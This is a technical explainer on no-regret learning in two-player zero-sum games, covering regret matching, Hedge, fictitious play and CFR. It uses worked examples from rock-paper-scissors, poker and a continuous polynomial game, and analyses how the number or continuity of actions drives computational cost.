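# No-regret learning in games with continuous or very large action sets: where the cost comes from and how to avoid it

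## Regret, equilibrium and the algorithms that link them

No-regret learning is a way of computing how to play a game well by playing it repeatedly. A program plays both sides, keeps a running score for every action that each side could have taken, and moves each side towards the actions with better scores. In a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, the players' average strategies approach an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Libratus and DeepStack, the programs that beat professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em poker, both relied on such methods.

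Keeping running scores requires a list of the actions. Many games have no such list because an action is a real number or a vector of real numbers, such as a price, a bid or a division of forces over several battlefields. The definitions below come from games with short lists of actions. Nearly all of them still apply when the actions are continuous, but most of the algorithms do not, at least not without changes.

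### Zero-sum games, equilibrium and exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a single function $u(x,y)$ describes both payoffs. It gives the amount the first player wins, and the second loses, when they choose actions $x$ and $y$ respectively. The first player tries to maximize $u$ and the second tries to minimize it. A player's action set contains all the moves available to them at one decision. In rock-paper-scissors, each action set has three members, and $u$ is 1 if the first player wins, 0 for a draw and −1 if the first player loses.

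A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over the action set, and its support is the set of actions it uses. A pure strategy puts all its probability on one action. $u(p,q)$ is the expected payoff when the players use mixed strategies $p$ and $q$. A best response is an action with the highest expected payoff against a given opponent strategy. No mixed strategy does better, since its expected payoff is an average of the payoffs of its actions.

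An equilibrium is a pair $(p,q)$ in which each strategy is a best response to the other. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, each player chooses every move with probability 1/3. All equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same expected payoff, called the value of the game, which is 0 for rock-paper-scissors.

Computed strategies are almost never exact, so there has to be a measure of how far off they are. Exploitability is the total that the two players could gain by switching to best responses:

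$$\max_x u(x,q)-\min_y u(p,y).$$

Exploitability is zero exactly at equilibrium. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors the first player mixes rock and paper equally and the second plays all three moves equally. The second player could gain 1/2 by switching to paper, which beats rock and ties with paper. The first player has nothing to gain, so the exploitability, the sum of the two gains, is 1/2. An $\varepsilon$-equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating. *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) instead defines the exploitability of a single strategy as how much worse it does against a best response than an equilibrium strategy does. Adding this quantity for the two players gives the sum used here, because the value of the game cancels.

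### Regret, and why low regret gives an equilibrium

Regret is the difference between what the best fixed action would have earned in hindsight and what the player actually earned. Suppose that over ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors an opponent plays rock five times, paper three times and scissors twice. Playing paper every round would have earned 5 − 2 = 3. A player who earned 1 has a total regret of 2, or 0.2 per round. This benchmark is modest because it uses one action for all ten rounds, not the best reply in each.

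A no-regret algorithm is a rule of play whose average regret per round goes to zero whatever the opponent does. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (Hazan, 2019) states this condition formally as total regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds. The condition must hold even if the opponent plays irrationally, changes strategy over time, or knows the algorithm.

The link to equilibrium takes only a few lines. Let two players meet for $T$ rounds of a zero-sum game with strategies $p_t$ and $q_t$, let $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ be the averages of those strategies, and let $A$ be the first player's average payoff over the rounds. Suppose that each player's average regret is at most $\varepsilon$. The best fixed action against the sequence $q_1,\dots,q_T$ earns on average exactly what it would earn against $\bar q$, because expected payoffs are linear in the opponent's probabilities.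 So the two regret conditions are

$$\max_x u(x,\bar q)-A\le\varepsilon,\qquad A-\min_y u(\bar p,y)\le\varepsilon.$$

Add them and $A$ disappears:

$$\max_x u(x,\bar q)-\min_y u(\bar p,y)\le 2\varepsilon.$$

The left side is the exploitability of $(\bar p,\bar q)$. Neither player can gain more than this by deviating, so the average strategies form a $2\varepsilon$-equilibrium.

The argument uses the zero-sum assumption to cancel $A$, which appears as one player's gain and the other's loss. It does not depend on the number of actions, so it carries over unchanged to intervals of actions.

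The lecture notes *Zero-sum Game + Boosting* use an asymmetric version, in which one player runs a no-regret algorithm and the other sees each round's mixed strategy and best-responds to it. The best-responder's regret is then at most zero, so the exploitability of the average strategies is at most $\varepsilon$ rather than $2\varepsilon$.

The theorem applies only to averages over rounds. The strategies in individual rounds can fluctuate indefinitely, and Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, warn that in practice they do. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for the final strategy alone.

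### Three update rules

Hart and Mas-Colell introduced **regret matching** in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*. For each action, the player tracks a cumulative regret, which is what that action would have earned so far minus what the player actually earned. On the next round, the player chooses each action with probability proportional to its regret, counting negative regrets as zero. If no regret is positive, the player can use any distribution, usually the uniform one.

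Neller and Lanctot work through two rounds of rock-paper-scissors. In the first, the player plays rock against paper and earns −1. Paper would have earned 0 and scissors 1, so the regrets for rock, paper and scissors are 0, 1 and 2, and the next strategy is (0, 1/3, 2/3). The player then draws scissors and faces rock. That round's regrets are 1, 2 and 0, which brings the totals to 1, 3 and 2 and makes the next strategy (1/6, 1/2, 1/3).

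*A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1997) introduced **Hedge**. The algorithm assumes losses between 0 and 1 and uses a parameter $\beta$ between 0 and 1. All actions start with the same weight, and in each round the player plays each action with probability proportional to its weight. After the round, the player multiplies each action's weight by $\beta^{\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the loss that action would have incurred. Many texts write this factor as $e^{-\eta\ell}$, which is the same rule with $\eta=-\ln\beta$.

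Suppose the opponent plays the same two moves, a defeat counts as loss 1, a draw as 1/2 and a win as 0, and $\beta=1/4$. After the opponent plays paper, the weights on rock, paper and scissors are 1/4, 1/2 and 1, so the strategy is (1/7, 2/7, 4/7). After the opponent plays rock, the weights become 1/8, 1/2 and 1/4, and the strategy is (1/7, 4/7, 2/7).

**Fictitious play**, proposed by George Brown around 1950, is the oldest of the three. Each player assumes that the opponent will pick at random from their past moves, and plays a best response. In rock-paper-scissors, if the opponent has played paper once, the best response is scissors. If the opponent has played paper once and rock once, paper earns 1/2 on average, scissors 0 and rock −1/2, so the best response is paper.

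| Rule | Strategy after paper | Strategy after paper, then rock |
|---|---|---|
| Regret matching | 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 |
| Hedge, $\beta=1/4$ | 1/7, 2/7, 4/7 | 1/7, 4/7, 2/7 |
| Fictitious play | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |

(Probabilities of rock, paper and scissors, in that order.)

All three algorithms rank scissors first and paper second, but they differ in how strongly they favour the better actions. Hedge gives every action some probability, regret matching plays only those with positive regret, and fictitious play plays only the best one.

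Fictitious play is not a no-regret algorithm because its moves are predictable. Suppose two players each show a coin, and one wins a point if the sides match while the other wins it if they differ. An opponent who knows that the first player uses fictitious play can predict every move and win every round, so the first player earns −1 per round. Against the same sequence of opponent moves, at least one of the two fixed choices, always heads or always tails, would have earned at least 0 on average, so the first player's average regret never falls below 1. Regret matching and Hedge avoid this problem by randomizing, and their average regret shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, with a factor that grows with the number of actions.

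When both players use fictitious play in a finite zero-sum game, their average strategies still converge to equilibrium, as Julia Robinson proved in 1951. According to *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025), the classical proof implies an error bound of order $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$ after $t$ rounds, where $m$ and $n$ are the numbers of actions. With ten actions per player, halving that bound takes $2^{18}$, or about 262,000, times as many rounds.

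Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play converges at rate $t^{-1/2}$, and experiments long supported him. Daskalakis and Pan disproved the conjecture in 2014, but their proof relied on an adversary choosing among tied best responses. Wang then gave a ten-by-ten game in which no ties occur after the first step and the error falls no faster than $t^{-1/3}$. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026) proved that, even without ties, the exponent can be arbitrarily close to zero. Karlin's rate does hold for some families of games, including those with diagonal payoff matrices and a generalization of rock-paper-scissors, as *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) recounts. Fictitious play therefore converges, and may well be fast on a given game, but its rate is not $t^{-1/2}$ in general.

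### Games played in turns

Poker is an extensive-form game. The players take turns moving through a tree, chance deals the cards, and some information is hidden, so the game does not fit in a small payoff table. In the version of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em that Brown and Sandholm use, each player starts with 20,000 dollars. One player puts 100 dollars into the pot, the other puts in 50, and each receives two private cards. The first player to act may fold, call, or raise by at least 100 dollars, up to all their money.

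Suppose the first player to act holds the king of spades and the king of hearts. The opponent's two cards come from the other 50, so 1,225 different positions in the tree look identical to the player with the kings. These positions form one information set, which is a set of positions a player cannot tell apart when choosing an action. The player has to use the same distribution over folding, calling and raising in all 1,225. A strategy for the whole game is a list of such distributions, one for each information set.

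It is possible to squeeze a game like this into a single table in which each "action" is a complete plan for every information set. The number of plans grows exponentially with the size of the game, however, so running regret matching on the table is hopeless. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, introduced, puts a separate regret-matching learner at every information set instead. The learner at information set $I$ keeps, for each action $a$ there, the counterfactual regret

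$$R(I,a)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\pi^t_{-i}(I)\,\bigl(v^t(I,a)-v^t(I)\bigr).$$

Here $v^t(I)$ is the player's expected payoff from $I$ onwards when everyone follows the strategies of round $t$, and $v^t(I,a)$ is the same payoff when the player is forced to take action $a$ at $I$. The weight $\pi^t_{-i}(I)$ is the probability that chance and the opponent bring play to $I$, leaving out the player's own earlier choices. The regret is called counterfactual because leaving out those choices values the action as if the player had been trying to reach $I$.

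Kuhn poker, a toy game played with a jack, a queen and a king, gives a short example. Each player stakes 1 chip and receives one card, and a single bet of 1 chip is possible. Suppose the second player holds the queen and faces a bet on the first iteration of CFR, when every strategy is still uniform. The probability that this player is dealt the queen and the opponent the jack is 1/6, and it is the same for the queen and the king. The opponent bets half the time with either card, so the weight of the information set is 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6.

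Calling wins 2 chips against the jack and loses 2 against the king, for an average of 0. Folding loses 1, so the uniform strategy is worth −1/2. The regret for calling is 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12 and the regret for folding is −1/12. On the next round, the learner therefore calls every time. If the opponent had bet only with the king, calling would have been worth −2 and the signs of the regrets would have been reversed.

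Such local learners suffice because a player's regret over the whole game is at most the sum of the positive parts of the largest counterfactual regret at each of that player's information sets. Zinkevich and colleagues prove this in the appendix to the full version of their paper, working up from the bottom of the game tree. At an information set where the player has no later decisions, the regret from that point on is the local regret. One step higher, it is at most the local regret plus the regrets from the information sets that can come next.

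The proof requires perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they knew or did. Under perfect recall, different actions lead to different later information sets, so the sum counts none of them twice. Each learner's local regret falls as $1/\sqrt T$, so the sum does too. The theorem of two inequalities then completes the proof.

The output is again an average strategy, but the average at $I$ weights each round by the probability that the player's own choices would lead to $I$ on that round. A round with probability 0.9 counts nine times as much as one with probability 0.1. Taking a plain average of the local distributions is a common implementation mistake. The result does not correspond to the average of the whole-game strategies, which is the average the theorem covers.

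Zinkevich and colleagues tested CFR on limit hold'em, a variant with fixed bet sizes, after grouping similar card sequences to shrink the game to about $1.65\times10^{12}$ states and 57 million information sets. Two billion iterations took under 14 days on four processors. Within the simplified game, the resulting strategy lost 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand to a best response, whereas always folding loses 750 thousandths. They could not compute how much the strategy would lose in the full game. Because bet sizes are fixed, a player never has more than three actions, so each learner stored at most three numbers. In no-limit hold'em, every legal raise is another action, so the learner must store another number for it.

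### When the actions form an interval

When the action set is a continuous range, such as all the numbers from −1 to 1, a mixed strategy is a probability measure, which assigns a probability to every measurable subset of the range. It can put all the probability on one point, divide it among finitely many points, or spread it continuously, as a bell curve does. Expected payoffs become integrals, but the definitions of best response, regret and exploitability do not change.

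A game with continuous action sets may have no equilibrium, even in mixed strategies. In one example, two players each pick a number from 0 to 1 and the higher number wins, except that 1 loses to everything below it. Against any mixed strategy, a player can win with probability arbitrarily close to 1 by picking a number just below 1. In an equilibrium, each player would therefore have to win with certainty, which is impossible because only one of them can win.

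The jump in the payoff at 1 causes the problem. *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* (Adam, Horčík and colleagues, 2020) states Irving Glicksberg's 1952 theorem for zero-sum games, which guarantees an equilibrium in mixed strategies whenever the payoff function is continuous and both action sets are compact. A set in ordinary space is compact if it is bounded and contains its edges.

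The theorem does not specify what the equilibrium looks like. Adam and colleagues point out that in some continuous games every equilibrium has an uncountable support, so no finite list of actions can express it. They also prove that for any $\varepsilon>0$ there is an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium in which both players use finitely many actions, so a computer can in principle always get close. But the number of actions may be large, and we may not know which ones to use.

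To check a proposed equilibrium, it is enough to test it against every single action of each player, since no mixture does better than its best part. In a game with a simple formula this takes school calculus. The example game, which comes from Parrilo, in *Polynomial games and sum of squares optimization*, has the payoff

$$u(x,y)=5xy-2x^2-2xy^2-y,\qquad x,y\in[-1,1],$$

with the $x$-player maximizing and the $y$-player minimizing. In equilibrium the $x$-player settles on $x=0.2$ every time. The $y$-player randomizes between the two ends of the interval, with probability 0.78 on the upper end, $y=1$, and 0.22 on the lower end, $y=-1$. The game's value is −0.48.

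Start with the $y$-player's options against $x=0.2$. The term $5xy$ becomes $y$ and cancels the $-y$ at the end, leaving

$$u(0.2,y)=-0.08-0.4y^2.$$

This is smallest at the two ends, $y=1$ and $y=-1$, where it equals −0.48, so any mixture of the two is a best response for the $y$-player.

Now fix the $y$-player's mixture. The average of $y$ is 0.78 − 0.22 = 0.56, and $y^2$ is always 1, so the $x$-player faces

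$$u(x,q)=2.8x-2x^2-2x-0.56=0.8x-2x^2-0.56.$$

The slope $0.8-4x$ is zero at $x=0.2$, where the payoff is 0.16 − 0.08 − 0.56 = −0.48. The curve bends downwards everywhere, so this is the only maximum. Neither player can gain by changing strategy, so the pair is an equilibrium.

This equilibrium is unique. In a zero-sum game, each player's equilibrium strategies are best responses to every equilibrium strategy of the other player. The $x$-player must therefore choose 0.2, and the $y$-player must play only the two endpoints, with an average of 0.56, because only that average puts the peak of the $x$-player's curve at 0.2.

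The $y$-player needs to randomize. Its best fixed action, about $y=0.21$, limits the $x$-player's payoff to about −0.094, while the mixture limits it to −0.48. Always playing $y=1$ is worse, because the $x$-player can reply with $x=0.75$ and earn 0.125. The pair $(x=0.2,\ y=1)$ therefore has exploitability 0.125 + 0.48 = 0.605, even though $x=0.2$ is optimal for the $x$-player.

A small error by the $x$-player raises exploitability more than a small error by the $y$-player. If the $y$-player raises the probability of $y=1$ from 0.78 to 0.80, the $x$-player's best reply earns −0.475, and the exploitability is 0.005. If the $x$-player moves from 0.2 to 0.25, the $y$-player replies with $y=-1$, the payoff drops to −0.875, and the exploitability is 0.395.

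## Where the number of actions enters the cost

Regret matching and Hedge keep a score for each of the $N$ actions. A larger $N$ increases the memory that holds the scores, the work of updating them in each round, the number of rounds needed to make the average regret small and, in a game played in turns, the size of the game tree. For Hedge, the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of $N$, whereas the tree grows as $N$ raised to the number of moves in the game.

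### The number of rounds

Suppose a player has $N$ actions and all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. After $T$ rounds, the average regret of Hedge is at most $\sqrt{\ln N/(2T)}$ if its learning rate is tuned to $T$, and that of regret matching is at most $\sqrt{N/T}$. Both bounds hold against any opponent, and their short proofs show where $N$ enters.

For Hedge, write the weight of an action with total loss $L$ as $e^{-\eta L}$. The $N$ weights all start at 1, so their sum starts at $N$. In a round in which the player's expected loss is $\ell$, the sum falls to at most $e^{-\eta\ell+\eta^2/8}$ times its old value. If the player loses $\hat L$ in total over $T$ rounds, the sum ends up no larger than $Ne^{-\eta\hat L+\eta^2T/8}$. It is also at least as large as the weight of the best action alone, $e^{-\eta L^*}$, where $L^*$ is that action's total loss. Taking logarithms gives

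$$\hat L-L^*\le\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

Setting $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln N/T}$ makes the two terms equal, and dividing by $T$ gives the bound. The number of actions matters because the best action starts with only $1/N$ of the total weight. Exponential weights make up that deficit quickly, so the bound depends on $N$ only through $\ln N$.

For regret matching, let $R_a$ be the total regret of action $a$, let $R_a^+ = \max(R_a, 0)$, and let $r_a$ be the regret that the next round adds. Because the player chooses actions in proportion to $R_a^+$, the sum of $R_a^+ r_a$ over all actions is zero. Each round therefore increases the sum of the squares of the $R_a^+$ by at most the sum of the $r_a^2$. If each $r_a$ is at most 1 in absolute value, this increase is at most $N$, the number of actions. After $T$ rounds the sum of squares is at most $NT$, so no single regret exceeds $\sqrt{NT}$.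 The bound grows with $\sqrt{N}$ rather than logarithmically in $N$ because every action can add to the sum of squares in each round.

The table gives the number of rounds needed to reduce the bound on average regret to 0.01, and the total number of score updates if every round updates every action's score.

| | $N=100$ | $N=1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge, rounds | 23,000 | 69,000 |
| Hedge, updates | 2.3 million | 69 billion |
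| Regret matching, rounds | 1 million | 10 billion |
| Regret matching, updates | 100 million | $10^{16}$ |

With a million actions and a billion updates a second, Hedge takes about a minute to reach an average regret of 0.01, and regret matching takes about four months. If both players reach that regret, the exploitability of their average strategies is at most 0.02. Halving the error takes four times as many rounds, and payoffs with a range of width $R$ take $R^2$ times as many as payoffs with a range of width 1. Payoffs in the example game run from −8 to 6, so $R = 14$ and the factor is 196.

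These are worst-case figures, and actual runs are usually much shorter. Suppose that one action out of a million has a payoff of 1 in every round and all the others have a payoff of 0. Regret matching plays uniformly in the first round and gets almost nothing. After that, only the good action has positive regret, so the player always chooses it. The average regret falls to 0.01 after 100 rounds, whereas the bound guarantees this only after 10 billion. Hedge, with its parameter tuned for 69,000 rounds, shifts its weight more gradually and builds up a total regret of about 346, or 0.005 per round, which is half its bound. The algorithm with the worse guarantee does much better here, so comparing bounds is a poor way to choose between the two.

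Hedge's logarithmic dependence on $N$ also relies on a weak benchmark, the best single fixed action. Swap regret uses a stricter benchmark, which lets the player replace every use of one action with another in hindsight, separately for each action. Low swap regret is not needed in two-player zero-sum games, but in games with more players it leads to a correlated equilibrium, a joint distribution over everyone's actions from which no player gains by deviating after learning their own action. The classical method runs one learner per action and needs a number of rounds at least proportional to $N$. In 2023 Dagan and colleagues, and independently Peng and Rubinstein, found algorithms that need only a power of $\ln N$ rounds when the target $\varepsilon$ is fixed. The exponent grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon$, so the improvement is large for a coarse target with a very large action set but useless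 for a target of 0.01.

### Work and memory in each round

To guarantee the same average regret, Hedge needs three times as many rounds with a million actions as with a hundred, but each round takes ten thousand times as much work. Almost all of the extra computation comes from going through the full list of actions in every round.

Computing the scores can take more work than storing them. If the opponent's strategy mixes $N$ actions, the expected payoff of one action is an average of $N$ numbers, so a full update needs $N^2$ payoffs. A player who updates against one action drawn at random from the opponent's strategy needs only $N$. *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning* (Hazan and Koren, 2015) credits Grigoriadis and Khachiyan (1995) with first noticing that this kind of sampling solves a game without reading its whole payoff table. With sampling, multiplicative-weights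 methods such as Hedge take about $N/\varepsilon^2$ total time, ignoring logarithms. An algorithm that can only look up individual payoffs cannot improve on the factor $N$, because a good action could be anywhere in the list.

Memory also grows in proportion to $N$. A regret-matching learner stores a cumulative regret and a running average probability for each action. For a million actions, this takes 16 megabytes in double precision, which is trivial for one decision but a serious burden for a game with millions of information sets.

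### Continuous action sets

An interval contains infinitely many actions, so an algorithm that uses a finite list must select some of them. How many it needs depends on how quickly the payoff changes. Suppose the action is a point in the cube $[0,1]^d$ and the payoff has Lipschitz constant 1, meaning that moving an action by some distance never changes the payoff by more than that distance, where distance is the largest difference in any coordinate. If every action must have a listed action within 0.01 of it, so that their payoffs differ by at most 0.01, the listed values in each coordinate can be 0.02 apart. This takes 50 values per coordinate and $50^d$ points in total.

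| Dimension $d$ | Points, $50^d$ | Rounds of Hedge for regret 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 19,600 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 39,100 |
| 3 | 125,000 | 58,700 |
| 5 | 312.5 million | 97,800 |
| 10 | $9.8\times10^{16}$ | 195,600 |

The number of rounds grows only in proportion to the dimension, since $\ln 50^d=d\ln 50$, but the number of points multiplies by 50 with each added coordinate. In ten dimensions Hedge would need less than 200,000 rounds, but running them at a billion updates a second would take about 600,000 years, and storing two numbers per point would take 1.5 million terabytes. With Euclidean distance, each coordinate needs even more values, about $50\sqrt d$, because the corner of a small cube is further from its centre.

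The example game has one-dimensional actions but steeper payoffs. The slope reaches 11 in $x$ and 10 in $y$, and each interval has length 2, so the same reasoning gives 1,100 values of $x$ and 1,000 of $y$. The equilibrium uses one value of $x$ and two of $y$. The grid sizes are calculated from the steepest slope and no other feature of the payoff, and a program that could locate the useful actions could use far fewer points.

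### Game trees

In a game played in turns, each move multiplies the number of possible sequences of play by the number of actions available. If two players each move $K$ times and have $U$ actions every time, there are $U^{2K}$ sequences. With $K=4$, going from three actions to four raises the number about tenfold, from 6,561 to 65,536, and ten actions give 100 million. If the actions come from a grid on an interval, halving the spacing roughly doubles $U$ and so multiplies the number of sequences by about 256.

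In limit hold'em poker, bet sizes are fixed and a player has at most three choices. In the no-limit game with 20,000 dollars per player, the player who opens the betting can fold, call, or raise to any whole-dollar total from 200 to 20,000, which gives 19,801 possible raises. An opponent who raises again must normally add at least as much as the last raise added. Under that rule, there are about 97 million ways to begin a hand with a raise and a re-raise, compared with one in limit hold'em. Each of these openings leads to different positions with their own information sets, and CFR places a learner at every information set.

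The tree also affects the number of rounds needed. CFR's guarantee adds up the regrets of all the local learners, so the bound on average regret is roughly $M\sqrt{U/T}$ for a player with $M$ information sets. This bound is usually very loose. For the limit hold'em computation by Zinkevich and colleagues, it comes to about 1,100 if half the information sets belong to each player and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Average regret cannot exceed 1 in that case, so the bound is uninformative, but the computed strategy was very close to equilibrium in the simplified game. Practitioners can therefore often ignore the tree's effect on the number of rounds, but not the time and memory needed to visit and store it.

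### Hedge without a list of actions

Hedge does not strictly need a list. Its rule is to play in proportion to the exponential of past payoffs, and that rule also defines a probability density over an interval or a region. If $u_1,\dots,u_t$ are the payoff functions of the past rounds, the next density is

$$p_{t+1}(x)\propto\exp\Bigl(\eta\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}u_\tau(x)\Bigr).$$

The earlier proof almost carries over. It fails only where it compares the total weight with the weight of the best action, since a single point of an interval has no weight at all. The remedy is to compare with a small box around the best point. If the payoffs have Lipschitz constant 1, every action in a box of radius $r$ has a total payoff within $rT$ of the best, and in the cube $[0,1]^d$ the box occupies at least $r^d$ of the volume. The term $\ln N$ becomes $d\ln(1/r)$, and the regret gains an extra $rT$. Choosing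 $r=1/\sqrt T$ and the best $\eta$ gives an average regret of at most

$$\frac{1+\tfrac12\sqrt{d\ln T}}{\sqrt T}.$$

This falls to 0.01 after about 72,000 rounds in one dimension and 450,000 in ten, even though the number of actions is infinite.

Balandat, Krichene and colleagues (2016), in *Minimizing Regret on Reflexive Banach Spaces and Learning Nash Equilibria*, prove a general version of this result. It covers compact sets that need not be convex or connected, as long as small balls around different points have comparable volumes. For Lipschitz payoffs, the average regret after $t$ rounds is of order $\sqrt{\ln t/t}$. They also show that no algorithm can do better than order $1/\sqrt t$ against every sequence of payoffs, so Hedge is within a factor $\sqrt{\ln t}$ of the best possible rate. The dimension affects the constant but not the rate. When both players use the method and observe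 how each of their actions would have performed, the distribution of the actions they have played converges to the set of equilibria with probability 1.

Hedge on a continuum is a special case of dual averaging, in which the player maximizes total past payoff minus a penalty for concentrating on a few actions. Hedge uses entropy to measure concentration. Krichene (2015) found in *Dual Averaging on Compactly-Supported Distributions And Application to No-Regret Learning* that other penalties can make the rate depend on the dimension. If the penalty is the integral of the squared density, the bound on average regret after $t$ rounds in $n$ dimensions shrinks only as $t^{-1/(2+n)}$. In ten dimensions, halving that bound takes 4,096 times as many rounds.

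For some payoffs the density is easy to handle. In the example game, the $x$-player's total payoff after $t$ rounds is a quadratic function of $x$ whose coefficients depend only on the sums of the opponent's past $y$ and $y^2$. The density is therefore a bell curve with variance $1/(4\eta t)$, cut off at −1 and 1. If the $y$-player has so far played only −1 and 1, averaging 0.56, the curve peaks at the equilibrium action, $x=0.2$. The $y$-player's density has peaks at −1 and 1, and the peak at 1 is higher if the past $x$ average less than 0.2 and lower if they average more. Each player needs to store only one or two numbers to summarize the history.

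Balandat and colleagues give another such game, in which both players choose a number between 0 and 1 and the payoff is $xy-a_1x-a_2y$, with $a_1=(e-2)/(e-1)$ and $a_2=1/(e-1)$. The Hedge density is always proportional to $e^{\alpha x}$, where $\alpha$ depends only on the sum of the opponent's past actions. In their simulation, $\alpha$ keeps oscillating around its equilibrium value of 1 for one player and −1 for the other, even after many rounds, but its average over time settles down. Hedge approaches an equilibrium in which both players randomize over the whole interval, although the game also has a much simpler one in which they always choose $x=a_2$ and $y=a_1$. These choices are an equilibrium because they make each player indifferent between all actions.

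Such shortcuts depend on the formula for the payoff. In general, the player has to compute the constant that makes the density integrate to 1, then draw an action from the density. Balandat and colleagues describe the update as efficient because it reduces to finding that constant. But checking any candidate for the constant requires integrating over the whole action set. This is easy in one or two dimensions, the only cases in their experiments. In ten dimensions, integrating on a grid again requires the $50^{10}$ points that the density was supposed to avoid.

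Random-walk sampling methods need no grid, but the sum of many payoff functions can have many peaks, and a walk may stay near one of them for a very long time. If $\eta$ times the total payoff is large, almost all the probability is near the highest peak, and drawing from the density is about as hard as finding the best action. Regret can still vanish with infinitely many actions, but each round can require a lot of computation.

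### Fictitious play

Fictitious play stores one best response per player per round instead of the list or the density, so its memory grows with the number of rounds, not the number of actions. In the example game, the best responses have formulas. The $y$-player chooses 1 if the average of the past $x$ is below 0.2 and −1 if it is above. Once all past $y$ are −1 or 1, the $x$-player chooses $(5m-2)/4$, where $m$ is the average of the past $y$, or the nearest point of the interval if that value falls outside it.

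Starting from $x=1$ and $y=1$, the $x$-player moves to 0.75, −0.5, −0.92 and −1, then back towards the middle. After ten rounds the average $x$ is −0.25, the average $y$ is 0.4, and the exploitability of the averaged strategies is still 2.27. The early moves cause most of this error, and their effect on the average shrinks only as more rounds are played.

Here additional actions lower the rate of convergence, as the counterexamples to Karlin's conjecture show. Rock-paper-scissors converges at Karlin's rate of $t^{-1/2}$. If both players start with rock and settle ties in a fixed order, they play rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times and so on. Wang's formulas for this pattern give an exploitability of $4/(9k)$ after $9k^2$ rounds, so it reaches 0.01 after about 18,000 rounds.

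Wang's ten-action game couples three copies of rock-paper-scissors. Play stays in one copy for a long run, then moves to the next. Meanwhile, the payoffs between copies change the scores so that each copy starts its next run as if it had made little progress before. The highest total score then grows as $k^2$ and the number of rounds as $k^3$, so the error, which is their ratio, is of order $t^{-1/3}$. The slowdown relative to rock-paper-scissors is mild at large errors but becomes severe as the target error shrinks. By Wang's formulas, in the same units as before, the error reaches 0.01 after a little over 100,000 rounds. Reaching 0.001 takes about 54 million rounds, compared with 1.8 million for rock-paper-scissors.

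*Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* applies the idea recursively. It adds $2k+3$ actions to a game whose error shrinks as $t^{-1/k}$ to make one whose error shrinks as $t^{-1/(k+1)}$. One of the new actions takes over when a run ends, and the others then restore the scores so that another long run can begin.

| Actions per player | Rate | Factor in rounds to halve the error |
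|---|---|---|
| 4 | $t^{-1/2}$ | 4 |
| 11 | $t^{-1/3}$ | 8 |
| 20 | $t^{-1/4}$ | 16 |
| 76 | $t^{-1/8}$ | 256 |

In this family, the exponent shrinks as one over the square root of the number of actions. A separate seven-action game has the rate $t^{-1/3}$. Robinson's upper bound would allow the exponent to shrink faster, as one over the number of actions, but it is not known whether a family of games without adversarial ties can be that slow.

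The convergence rate of fictitious play can depend on the number of actions when an adversary breaks ties. *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) shows this for the game in which the first player wins 1 if both players choose the same action and nothing otherwise. It builds a slow run for each number of actions from the run for one fewer, and with $n$ actions the error falls only as $t^{-1/n}$. For the same game with ties broken in a fixed order, *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono, 2019) proves that the error falls as $t^{-1/2}$ and no faster.

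Daskalakis and Pan also simulated fictitious play on games with independent random payoffs, and on games from their own construction with random tie-breaking. In both cases it seemed to converge at Karlin's rate. The slow games were carefully built, so they are weak evidence about how fictitious play behaves on games not designed to slow it down.

### The part that no algorithm removes

Fictitious play shows that a program can act without a list of actions if it can find best responses another way, such as with a formula or an optimizer. Hazan and Koren studied how much a fast best-response routine reduces the dependence on $N$. In their model, looking up a single payoff takes one unit of time, and so does obtaining the best response to a mixed strategy, once the program has spent the time to write that strategy down. They found that the total time to reach average regret $\varepsilon$ drops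 from about $N/\varepsilon^2$ to about $\sqrt N/\varepsilon^2$, and that no algorithm can improve on $\sqrt N$ in general.

Their algorithm builds on the leader, the action with the best total so far, which a single call to the routine finds. If only a few different actions ever lead, the algorithm can spread its weight over those. If many do, it also draws about $\sqrt N$ actions at random, which probably include one of the last $\sqrt N$ different actions to lead. The algorithm does nearly as well as the best sampled action until that action leads for the last time, and after that at most $\sqrt N$ different leaders remain.

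The improvement is theoretical for games of ordinary size. With a million actions, the proof guarantees an exploitability of 0.01 with 90% probability after about $4\times10^{14}$ rounds. Hedge's bound guarantees the same exploitability after about $5\times10^{11}$ score updates.

The lower bound is easiest to see with one player facing a fixed sequence of opponent moves. Number the $N=n^2$ actions and divide them into $n$ consecutive blocks of $n$. In each block, pick one action at random and call it good. The player loses nothing in a round if both sides play good actions and the player's action is numbered at least as high as the opponent's. Otherwise the player loses 1. In round $t$, the opponent plays the good action of block $t$.

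The good action of the last block would have lost nothing in any round, so the player has to find a good action from a block that the opponent has not yet reached. The best-response routine does not help, because a correct best response to the opponent's moves so far is the latest of those moves, which the player already knows and which will lose to the next one. The player therefore has to look up payoffs one at a time. Each block's good action is in a random place among $n$, so $m$ look-ups find it with probability at most $2m/n$. An average regret below 1/2 requires success at least half the time, which takes at least $n/4=\sqrt N/4$ look-ups. With a million actions that is only 250, but the number doubles whenever $N$ quadruples.

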